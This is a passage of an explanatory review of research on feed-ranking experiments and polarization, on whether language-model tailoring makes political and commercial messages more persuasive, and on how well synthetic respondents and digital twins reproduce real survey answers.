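| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks | Chronological to ranked | More conservative opinions, no change in affective polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks | Ranked to chronological | None detected |

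Duration does not explain why the results differ. Changing people's feeds for a week on X changed their feelings, while doing so for three months on Facebook made no detectable difference.

The amount of politics in the feed is a more plausible explanation. About 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook was political. The share was 32% in Piccardi and colleagues' study, which excluded people whose feeds had very little political content, and about half in Gauthier and colleagues'. Nyhan and colleagues removed many like-minded posts, but a lot of them would have been about families, hobbies and other nonpolitical topics.

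The type of political content probably matters as well. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. Piccardi and colleagues almost eliminated a different category, which had made up a tenth of the feed. When they instead added like-minded posts that were also hostile, people felt colder towards the other party. A post that matches the reader's politics may therefore do little to polarize them unless it also attacks their opponents.

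Whether researchers add something to a feed or take it away also matters, though not in every case. The X algorithm affected opinions when people switched it on, while the Facebook experiments mostly took things away. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, however, removing hostile posts changed feelings about as much as adding them did. This may be because the browser extension removed hostile posts from the For You feed even when they came from accounts the person followed, whereas switching to a chronological feed leaves those accounts in place. Feelings may also depend on what someone has read that day, while an opinion about Ukraine can last after the person stops seeing the posts that led to it.

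The choice of outcome could also hide an effect. Several of Nyhan and colleagues' measures recorded how well people's views matched their own ideology. If a feed made everyone slightly more conservative, conservatives would match their ideology better and liberals would match theirs worse, so the average might not change. Gauthier and colleagues' index measured movement from left to right and would detect such a shift. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared how liberals and conservatives responded, so such canceling is unlikely to explain their whole result.

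Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party identity and feelings about the other party may be harder to change than opinions about recent events. Their participants could become more sceptical of the investigations into Trump without becoming Republicans or disliking Democrats more.

### One person's feed and everyone's

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small number of people. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that such experiments can't establish what social media do to a society. They compare the problem to testing whether high demand causes blackouts. If engineers increase demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they increase it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. In both cases the two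 groups look the same, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that demand has no effect.

A simple formula shows how this could happen with feeds. Let x be 1 if a person has the ranked feed and 0 if they have the chronological one, and let m be the share of all users who have the ranked feed. Suppose a person's level of polarization is:

Polarization = starting level + a × x + b × m

Here a is the effect of the person's own feed, and b is the effect of everyone else's, for example when Nora's angrier posts reach her cousin. An experiment that compares two small groups on the same platform measures only a, because m is the same for both. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.10, the experiment would measure an effect of 0.02, but moving everyone from chronological to ranked feeds would increase polarization by 0.12. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues recognised a version of this problem in their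 own experiment.

The number b could also be negative. If angry posts from one side made many other users more careful to be polite, changing everyone's feed would have a smaller effect than the experiment suggested. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' argument therefore weakens conclusions from positive results as well as null ones. Gauthier and colleagues' figure of 0.12 standard deviations measures the effect of changing one person's feed while most other users keep theirs, so it may be a poor estimate of how X's algorithm has affected American opinion.

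Bak-Coleman and colleagues also warn against assuming that removing a feature reverses the effect of introducing it. In their example, people who have used the language app Duolingo for years and stop for a week would remain about as fluent as before, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Gauthier and colleagues found the same difficulty with switching off X's algorithm.

Some researchers have studied larger populations by comparing places where internet access or social media use grew at different times for unrelated reasons. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that these studies fairly consistently associate social media with more hate crime, lower trust or greater polarization. Such studies can include the effects people have on one another. But they estimate the effect of the internet or a whole platform, so they can't show how much of that effect comes from the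 ranking of posts.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend longer studies and experiments that recruit groups of connected users. For example, a platform could choose 100 towns whose residents mostly follow one another, give everyone in 50 of them a chronological feed, and survey residents of all 100 for several years. Nora and her cousin would then usually have the same type of feed, and comparing the towns would capture most of the effect they have on each other. Outside researchers could not do this alone, because they can't change the feed of everyone in a town.

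## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

The experiments on feeds changed which posts people saw. Personalised persuasion changes the message itself to suit what the sender knows or infers about the recipient. To test whether this helps, researchers need to compare the tailored message with the best single message the sender could have shown to everyone. Many studies instead compare it with no message, or with a message tailored to someone else, and both comparisons make tailoring look more useful than it is.

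Suppose the campaign for the car ban has one message about clean air and one about safe streets, and half the adults in Nora's city drive. The messages raise support for the ban by these amounts on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Drivers | Non-drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air for everyone | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe streets for everyone | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Each group gets its better message | 6 | 8 | 7 |
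| Each group gets its worse message | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Tailoring gains 7 points over sending no message, 3.5 over sending people the wrong messages, and 1.5 over sending everyone the message about safe streets. Only the last figure measures what the campaign gains from knowing who drives.

The gain exists because the two groups respond best to different messages. It would not be enough for one group to be easier to persuade. If safe streets moved drivers by 6 points and non-drivers by 12, and clean air moved them by 3 and 6, the campaign should send everyone the same message. In general, let e(m, g) be the effect of message m on group g, and let s<sub>g</sub> be the group's share of the audience:

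Gain = Σ s<sub>g</sub> × max<sub>m</sub> e(m, g) − max<sub>m</sub> Σ s<sub>g</sub> × e(m, g)

This can't be negative, but it assumes that the campaign knows everyone's group and each group's best message. If the campaign guesses the group correctly with probability p, the average effect in the example is 7p + 3.5(1 − p), which exceeds 5.5 only if p is above about 0.57. A campaign that assumes Nora is a driver because she finishes motoring videos may do worse than one that knows nothing about her.

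### Matching ads to personality

The best-known field test is reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used likes as a substitute. A database of users who had taken a personality questionnaire showed, for example, that people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted.

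In the first of three campaigns, researchers wrote introverted and extraverted ads for a British beauty retailer and showed both kinds to introverted and extraverted women. Women who saw an ad that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, but no more likely to click. Purchases were rare, at about 15 per 100,000 women for matching ads and 10 for mismatched ones.

The figure of 1.54 compares the right ad with the wrong one. The study's counts also allow a comparison with the better single ad:

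| Purchases per 100,000 women reached | Introverted ads | Extraverted ads |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women | 11.4 | 14.4 |

If the two audiences were the same size, matching would produce 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women, and showing everyone the introverted ads would produce 13.6. The gain would be 11% instead of 54%. Even this smaller gain depends on the difference between 117 and 90 purchases by extraverted women, which could be due to chance.

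The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. Matching ads led to 1.31 times as many installations per person as mismatched ads. But the ad designed for people low in openness had the higher installation rate in both audiences. Among people low in openness, its rate was 0.96%, compared with 0.41% for the other ad. Among people high in openness, the rates were 0.54% and 0.48%. Showing that ad to everyone would have worked at least as well as matching ads to personality.

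The third campaign came closer to the right comparison. The researchers advertised a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience, using either the company's standard ad, which promised "intense action", or a calmer one about winding down after a hard day. The calmer ad had an installation rate of 0.37%, against 0.32% for the standard one. The calmer ad may have worked better for any audience, although Matz and colleagues report additional evidence that this does not fully explain the difference.

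Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the experiments did not adequately control for other factors that could affect the results. The main suspected factor is ad delivery, because Facebook chose which eligible users saw each ad. If it showed the extraverted ads to the extraverted women who were most likely to buy, those ads would produce more purchases even if their wording made no difference.

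The original team replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain the results. The published counts can't settle the dispute, but they show that delivery was uneven. Among people low in openness, the matching crossword ad reached 18,210 users and the mismatched ad 8,926. An advertiser might not care whether the extra sales came from the wording or from Facebook's choice of audience, but only an effect of the wording would be evidence of personalised persuasion.

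### Political messages written by GPT-4

Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign which message each person sees. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) describe a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues as the most extensive evaluation until then. The study found that political microtargeting, which tailors messages to people's demographic and political traits, had a significant advantage over untargeted messages, but this depended on the issue.

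Hackenburg and Margetts then tested whether GPT-4 could do the tailoring. They asked American participants about themselves and gave GPT-4 up to nine of the answers, so that it could write a message for each person on one of four issues. Other participants read a message tailored to attributes they did not have, a generic message written without personal data, or no message. Compared with no message, agreement rose by these numbers of percentage points:

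| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored to wrong attributes | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The overall difference between tailored and generic messages was not statistically significant, but the generic messages did significantly better on China and NATO. On NATO, correct tailoring still did significantly better than wrong tailoring, so GPT-4 had apparently used the personal details sensibly.

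Ideal tailoring would always be at least as persuasive as a generic message, because the sender could choose the generic one whenever it worked better, but GPT-4 did not have that option. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments may depend on the issue rather than the audience, that GPT-4 may misjudge what different groups believe, or that it may stereotype a varied group by reducing it to its most common opinion. Each additional personal attribute used for tailoring raised the effect by 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

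The study's participants leaned Democratic, and most already agreed with the position on renewable energy, which left little room for any message to change their minds. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had a similar result. Nearly all of its AI-written messages changed attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but there was no evidence that tailored messages did better than a single generic one.

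Studies that match messages to personality have found more support for tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than untailored ones, in studies with 1,788 participants in total. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that personality-matched political ads remained more persuasive than untargeted ads even when a popup warned people about the targeting.

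*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also reports small but consistent benefits in four studies. It estimates that better matching would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people, which it argues could decide a close election. However, the estimate compares a matching ad with a typically mismatched one, not with the single ad that works best overall. It also counts people as persuaded if their rating of the ad's persuasiveness crosses the middle of a five-point scale. Nora could rate an ad for the car ban as persuasive and still vote against the ban.

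### What the 81.2% figure compares

The most widely quoted evidence for tailoring by a language model comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated an assigned side of a topic, such as school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

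The outcome was the odds of agreeing more with the opponent's side afterwards. The researchers compared each type of debate with one between two humans who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

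The 81.2% increase therefore combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the data. The effect of the data alone is the ratio of the first two rows, 1.812/1.219 ≈ 1.49, or about 49% higher odds. Salvi and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with only 150 debates of each kind, it is fairly weak evidence that tailoring helps.

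An increase in odds also sounds larger than the matching increase in probability. Suppose 30% of people who debate a human end up above a certain level of agreement with their opponent, which is odds of 30 to 70. Based on the estimates in the table, that share would be 34% for GPT-4 without data and 44% for GPT-4 with data. The study's other headline figure, that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, restates the same result (1.812/2.812) and leaves out ties.

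In every condition except personalised GPT-4, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from preventing this shift rather than from persuading people. It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the personal data, because its arguments scored much the same on measures of style with and without the data. On the topics people felt most strongly about, the effect of personalised GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

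Later work sometimes confuses the two comparisons. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the debates as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and describes the 81.2% as a gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data". That is literally true, but the persuader was a human. The paper's own experiment uses personalised messages for every model, so it cannot show whether personalisation helped.

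Replacing a human with a language model does not reliably increase persuasion on its own. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between the two. Only the debate study included tailored messages, so the meta-analysis adds little evidence about tailoring.

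### Personal data or more information?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) measured the effect of tailoring much more precisely. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations in which a model tried to persuade someone lasted nine minutes on average.

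The researchers used personal data in three ways. They added the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal data, or used the data to choose between possible replies. The data included the person's opinion and reasons and up to nine demographic and political details. Without personalisation, the effect was 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points overall (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any of the three experiments.

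Several other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to provide information | 2.29 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The instruction to provide information was more persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible (95% confidence interval for the difference 1.84 to 2.75). Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than the basic instruction. This result is surprising if persuasion depends mainly on fitting an argument to the audience.

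These figures are changes in average agreement, not percentages of people who changed sides. An average change of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.43, or that one person in a hundred moved by 43 and nobody else moved. Even the full 8.5 points might change few decisions. If Nora's agreement with a statement against the car ban fell from 80 to 71.5, she would still oppose the ban.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims made by the models and found that the instructions and training methods that increased persuasion also systematically reduced accuracy. "Information" here means any checkable claim, true or false. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, but this estimate comes from comparing rhetorical strategies that also differed in other ways. The study therefore does not show that a campaign would persuade more people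 by giving them better information.

A chatbot can also tailor a conversation to someone without having data about them in advance. If Nora tells it that she drives her grandmother to the hospital, it can talk about exemptions for patients. The 0.43 points are what a profile adds to a conversation that can already respond to what the person says. Talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was about 3 to 3.6 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. This may be because the replies suited the person, or because a conversation takes longer and includes more claims. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a static one.

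The experiment also paid people to take part, so it could not show whether tailoring attracts attention in the first place, which could matter a great deal to an advertiser. In the 2017 puzzle game campaign, the tailored ad increased the click rate by about 30% and installations by about 15%.

### Messages for the wrong person

Most of these experiments used details that people had supplied about themselves. Platforms and campaigns often have to guess these details, so they also need to know what happens when they guess wrong. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested this with donation appeals by GPT-4.5 and by human writers. Each participant saw six short posts for cancer research charities and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, others to the opposite traits,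 and some were generic.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals had no significant advantage over generic ones, and appeals tailored to somebody else raised less money. In the second, with 642 people, correct tailoring helped. People gave 13.7% of their bonus to each correctly tailored appeal, compared with 11.1% to each generic one and 11.0% to each one tailored to somebody else. They were giving away real money rather than answering a survey, but the stakes were tiny, and the benefit of correct tailoring was about a quarter of a cent.

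The two experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts but different human writers. In the second, the writers wrote for people in their own demographic group, which may have helped them tailor their appeals. The donation averages combine human and AI posts, so they do not show how much GPT-4.5's tailoring contributed.

In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's correctly tailored appeals about as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but they rated its wrongly tailored appeals lower, at 4.55. Wrong tailoring did not significantly affect the ratings of human-written posts, perhaps because the human writers followed the profiles less closely. The test probably overstates the usual effect of a mistake, since a campaign would seldom get someone's age, gender, politics and religion all wrong at once.

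A message can also respond to what someone has just written. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used LLaMA2-13B, a relatively small language model, to write replies to toxic comments in political communities on Reddit. They tested 36 versions, which differed in their training and in whether they used the preceding conversation, the user's past comments or a summary of that user.

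A few simple tailoring methods that combined the conversation with the user's past comments produced replies that people rated as more persuasive than generic ones. Many other methods brought no improvement, and some made the replies worse. Because so many methods were tried, the successful ones need another test to rule out luck. The raters were recruited to judge the replies and were not the users who had posted the toxic comments.

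An impartial judge may find a reply well suited to someone who has just insulted a stranger, but that person may still react badly to it. Cima and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies adapted to the hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

### Heart rates and newer models

Recent research has also used signals from the body instead of profiles. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had two conversations before learning that the chatbot could receive these measurements, and two afterwards. The chatbot received them in one conversation of each pair.

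When people did not know about the measurements, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale if it had received them. Across all conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the measurements than when it did not (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point in that direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

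These effects are large, but the study does not show that the body measurements caused them. When GPT-4 Turbo received the measurements, it was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It then asked fewer questions, and people may have found this more assertive style persuasive whether or not it suited their mood. Giving the chatbot another person's measurements with the same instructions would separate the two explanations, as the donation experiments did by swapping profiles.

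Better writing can matter even without data about the reader. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found no significant preference between AI-written and human-written ads when both matched people's personalities, with people choosing the AI's ads 51.1% of the time. In a second study, which used ads based on general principles of persuasion, people chose the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. The studies used different kinds of ads and did not compare tailored ads with generic ones, so they can't show which approach works better.

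The newest models in the large British study date from early 2025, as does GPT-4.5, which the donation experiments used. Newer models may tailor messages more skilfully, but they may also write better generic ones, so the gain from tailoring won't necessarily grow. And if nearly everyone in Nora's city finds the same argument for the car ban most convincing, even perfect knowledge of each resident will add very little, however good the model is.

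## Can a simulated audience replace a real one?

A campaign unsure which argument for the car ban will work could test its messages on simulated residents before sending them to real ones. Each simulated resident, or synthetic respondent, is a language model prompted to answer as a described person would. When the description comes from one real person's data, researchers call the synthetic respondent a digital twin.

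The simplest kind of simulated audience needs only a short profile of each person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gives a full example prompt. It tells the model to role-play as a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town who has a paid job and is coping on her present income. It also lists how much she values 21 things, such as safety, adventure and the environment. The model must then say how worried she is about climate change by choosing one of five answers, without explanation. Running the same prompt with 1,000 different profiles simulates a survey of 1,000 people without questioning any of them.

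A digital twin uses far more information. For one public dataset, about 2,000 Americans spent almost two and a half hours each answering more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. Each twin's prompt contains about 128,000 characters of these answers. Another team used transcripts of two-hour interviews conducted by an AI.

Synthetic respondents are sold for market research mainly because they are faster and cheaper than surveys and can imitate people who are hard to recruit, such as senior managers. One such company, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). Pollsters are more cautious. Pew Research Center has built twins of its own survey panellists as an experiment but does not use AI to simulate public opinion in its published polls, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated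 polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

### The case for simulation

Much of the interest dates from 2023, when Argyle and colleagues showed that a language model given Americans' demographic profiles could reproduce patterns of attitudes from national surveys. Suchecki and Florès also describe a commercial test from 2025, in which Maier and colleagues compared synthetic responses with 9,300 human ones from 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. The language models wrote a sentence or two about each product, and software converted the text into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. The resulting ranking of the products by purchase intent reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability, the agreement expected if a company surveyed people twice. This ranking may be all a company needs to choose between product ideas.

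Kinzinger and Hartmann tried to predict individuals' answers by building digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey not designed for this purpose. They tested the twins on 183 questions left out of the prompts, and the best accuracy was 78.8%. Giving a model more of a person's answers improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, and a plain list of past questions and answers worked better than a written summary of the person.

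Accuracy in this research is not the percentage of answers the twin gets exactly right. For each answer, it is:

Accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If Nora answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. A program that always answered 4 would score 71% if people's answers were spread evenly over the seven points. The correlation across people is more informative because it is high only if people who give higher answers have twins who do too. The best correlation for the German twins was 0.590.

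### Matching averages

Suppose Nora, Omar and Priya drive, while Tom, Ines and their neighbour Leo do not. All six rate their support for the car ban from 0 to 10, and a language model that knows only who drives answers for each of them:

| | Real answer | Synthetic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nora (drives) | 2 | 3 |
| Omar (drives) | 0 | 3 |
| Priya (drives) | 7 | 3 |
| Tom | 10 | 7 |
| Ines | 8 | 7 |
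| Leo | 3 | 7 |

Drivers average 3 and non-drivers average 7 in both columns, so the synthetic answers are sufficient if the campaign only wants those averages. But they miss Priya, who drives and supports the ban, and Leo, who doesn't drive and opposes it. They also include nobody as committed as Omar or Tom, yet the accuracy is still 73%.

The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 12.7 for the real answers and 4 for the synthetic ones. Driving accounts for 4 of the 12.7, or 32%, in the real answers and all of the variance in the synthetic ones. A model can also exaggerate the difference between groups. If it gave every driver a 2 and every non-driver an 8, the overall average would still be correct at 5, but driving would produce a variance of 9. That is 71% of the total variance in the real answers, more than twice the real effect of driving.

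### Fourteen thousand Europeans

Suchecki and Florès measured the same thing with real data. They built synthetic versions of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, using 31 attributes that covered each person's country, circumstances and values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions about topics such as trust, immigration, religion and climate change, and the researchers compared each answer with the real person's.

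For each question, they calculated how much variation the profile explained, in units of human variance:

Explained variation = R² × variance of synthetic answers / variance of human answers

R² is the share of the variation in a set of answers that a statistical model can predict from the profile. The averages over the 15 questions were:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
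| Variation explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation left unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The profile had 3.2 times as much influence on Gemini's answers as on people's, and 2.4 times as much on GPT-5-mini's. The synthetic answers lacked most of the variation found among real people with the same profile. Synthetic answers to different questions were also more closely related to each other than human answers were. By the researchers' measure, people's answers to the 15 questions varied in nearly ten independent ways, and the synthetic answers in about five.

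The synthetic answers depended heavily on the profile, but their correlation with the matched person's answers was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, since 31 attributes cannot determine anyone's opinions. But an ordinary statistical model that predicted people's answers from the same attributes reached 0.44. It had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same questions, and a company that already had those answers would have less need for a simulation.

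The synthetic answers followed the typical answer for a profile more closely than real people's answers did. Their correlation with the statistical model's predicted answer was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real people. This helps explain how synthetic respondents can rank groups or products well but give a company little information about any one customer.

The two language models seem to have relied too much on profile attributes that sounded like the question. In GPT-5-mini's answers about whether people felt personally responsible for reducing climate change, how much the person valued nature accounted for 62% of the variation explained by the profile. Among the real respondents, it accounted for 25%, and their country mattered more. On whether children should learn obedience, the profile produced more variation in each model's answers than the total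 variation in real people's answers.

Human answers also contain noise that no profile could predict. Someone who rates their trust in others at 6 today might say 7 tomorrow. Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain why GPT-5-mini's answers were so much more predictable. That seems like too much noise for a well-tested survey.

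Asking the model again does not restore the missing variety. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 profiles, the variation between its attempts was only 12% of the variation among people that the profiles did not explain. Giving the model less information also made its answers more uniform. Removing the three attributes that most influenced the answers to each question raised the share of answers choosing the most common option from 45% to 55%.

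Some features of the study may have affected these results. The prompts were in English for all 28 countries and described each person as a "consumer" even for political questions. They also always listed values immediately before the question, which may have encouraged the models to rely on those values. Both models are weaker than the best available in late 2026. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so the findings do not obviously serve a commercial interest.

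### Twins built from 500 answers

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether describing people in more detail makes simulations of them more individual. They ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to interest in a job. People from the 500-question dataset took part in the new studies, and their digital twins answered the same questions.

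| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between twins built from 14 details and those built from more than 500 answers was not statistically significant. The correlation did improve, which is possible because a twin can become better at ranking people without coming closer to their answers. In an example by Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. The demographic twins' ratings might both be 3, while the full twins' ratings might be 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the full twins' ratings show which person feels less in control.

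The twins' averages were also wrong, by 0.35 standard deviations for a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues estimate that these averages are about as accurate as those from ten real people. Adding more twins would not help much, because most of the error comes from a bias they share. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports a similar average error of 0.37 to 0.40 standard deviations for simpler synthetic respondents.

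Some of the biases concern technology. Compared with the people they represented, the twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms and considered targeted advertising less intrusive. They were also more likely to choose online content to influence later recommendations. A platform that used twins to learn how people feel about its recommender system could get a misleadingly favourable answer. The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or stronger political views.

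These results come mainly from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but the highest correlation in any version was 0.232.

The correlation was much higher for the German twins, probably because their test was easier. Their held-out questions came from the same survey as the answers in their prompts, so a twin might have to predict one fact about someone's household from several related ones, whereas Peng and colleagues' studies used new questions and materials. The relevance of the information can also matter more than the amount. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), twins that received only the answers most relevant to personality predicted personality test results nearly as well as twins that received everything.

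Researchers also calculate correlations in different ways. The twins built from two-hour interviews have a much higher reported correlation than 0.197, but their creators calculated it across questions for each person. If nearly everyone likes holidays more than queues, any twin that predicts this will get a high correlation across those two questions, even if its predictions don't distinguish Nora from Tom. Peng and colleagues' method compares people on the same question, which is what a campaign needs to decide who should get which message.

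### Real people the models miss

A synthetic audience doesn't have to reproduce Nora herself if it contains somebody like her. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this using two American surveys, with 100 questions from each. They treated each person's 100 answers as a single point and measured how far it was from the nearest synthetic respondent. They then compared this with the distance to the nearest other real person:

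Coverage gap = distance to the nearest synthetic respondent / distance to the nearest real respondent

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the measure focuses on the people whom the synthetic sample represents worst. A second sample of real people has a gap of about 1. The six language models had these gaps:

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
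|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model with links between answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The second row comes from a very crude method that answers each question at random, in proportion to how many real people chose each option, without considering the other questions. It could easily create an atheist who prays every day, but it still covered the real respondents better than the language models did. It used their answers, which the language models did not have, so it is a benchmark rather than an alternative to asking people.

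Some models produced respondents clustered too closely around typical sets of answers, while others sometimes produced combinations unlike those of any real person. Models usually did better when they were more capable or were given all their earlier answers for the same respondent, but none did as well as the statistical model in the last row.

Generating more synthetic respondents narrowed the gaps slowly. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still had gaps above 1 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, they would need at least 500,000.

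### Predicting the results of experiments

A campaign comparing two messages may not need to know the exact level of support. Suppose a message about safe streets raises real support for a ban from 40% to 46%, and one about clean air raises it to 42%. A simulated audience that always overstated support by 15 points would put it at 55% with no message, 61% with the safe streets message and 57% with the clean air message. Every figure would be wrong, but the campaign would still choose the more effective message, because the error is the same each time.

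This may be one reason why language models have done well at predicting experiments. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes an earlier report by the team, in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) achieved 78% accuracy on 276 economics field experiments, but accuracy was lower when the experiments involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

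However, a bias cancels out only if it affects both messages equally. Suchecki and Florès's synthetic Europeans expressed more worry about climate change than real Europeans did. Such an audience might respond too strongly to the clean-air message and lead the campaign to choose it over the better one.

Models may also reproduce the results of famous experiments because their training data included descriptions of them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The models tested by Zhang and Ma reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 well-known effects found in human participants. In one task, people's estimates of the number of African countries depend on a number they have just seen, but some models gave the correct answer, 54, almost every time.

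Persuasion is also hard to simulate, because the simulation has to get both people's initial opinions and their responses to new information right. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated a political statement, saw how others had rated it, and could then change their minds. Twelve language models imitated the 341 participants, based on their demographics and personality. The highest correlation between a model's initial beliefs and the participants' was 0.31. Eleven of the models moved towards the opinions of others more consistently than people did, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. If a campaign tested a message saying that most residents supported the ban, a simulated audience like this would probably make the message look more persuasive than it was.

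### What a campaign could test

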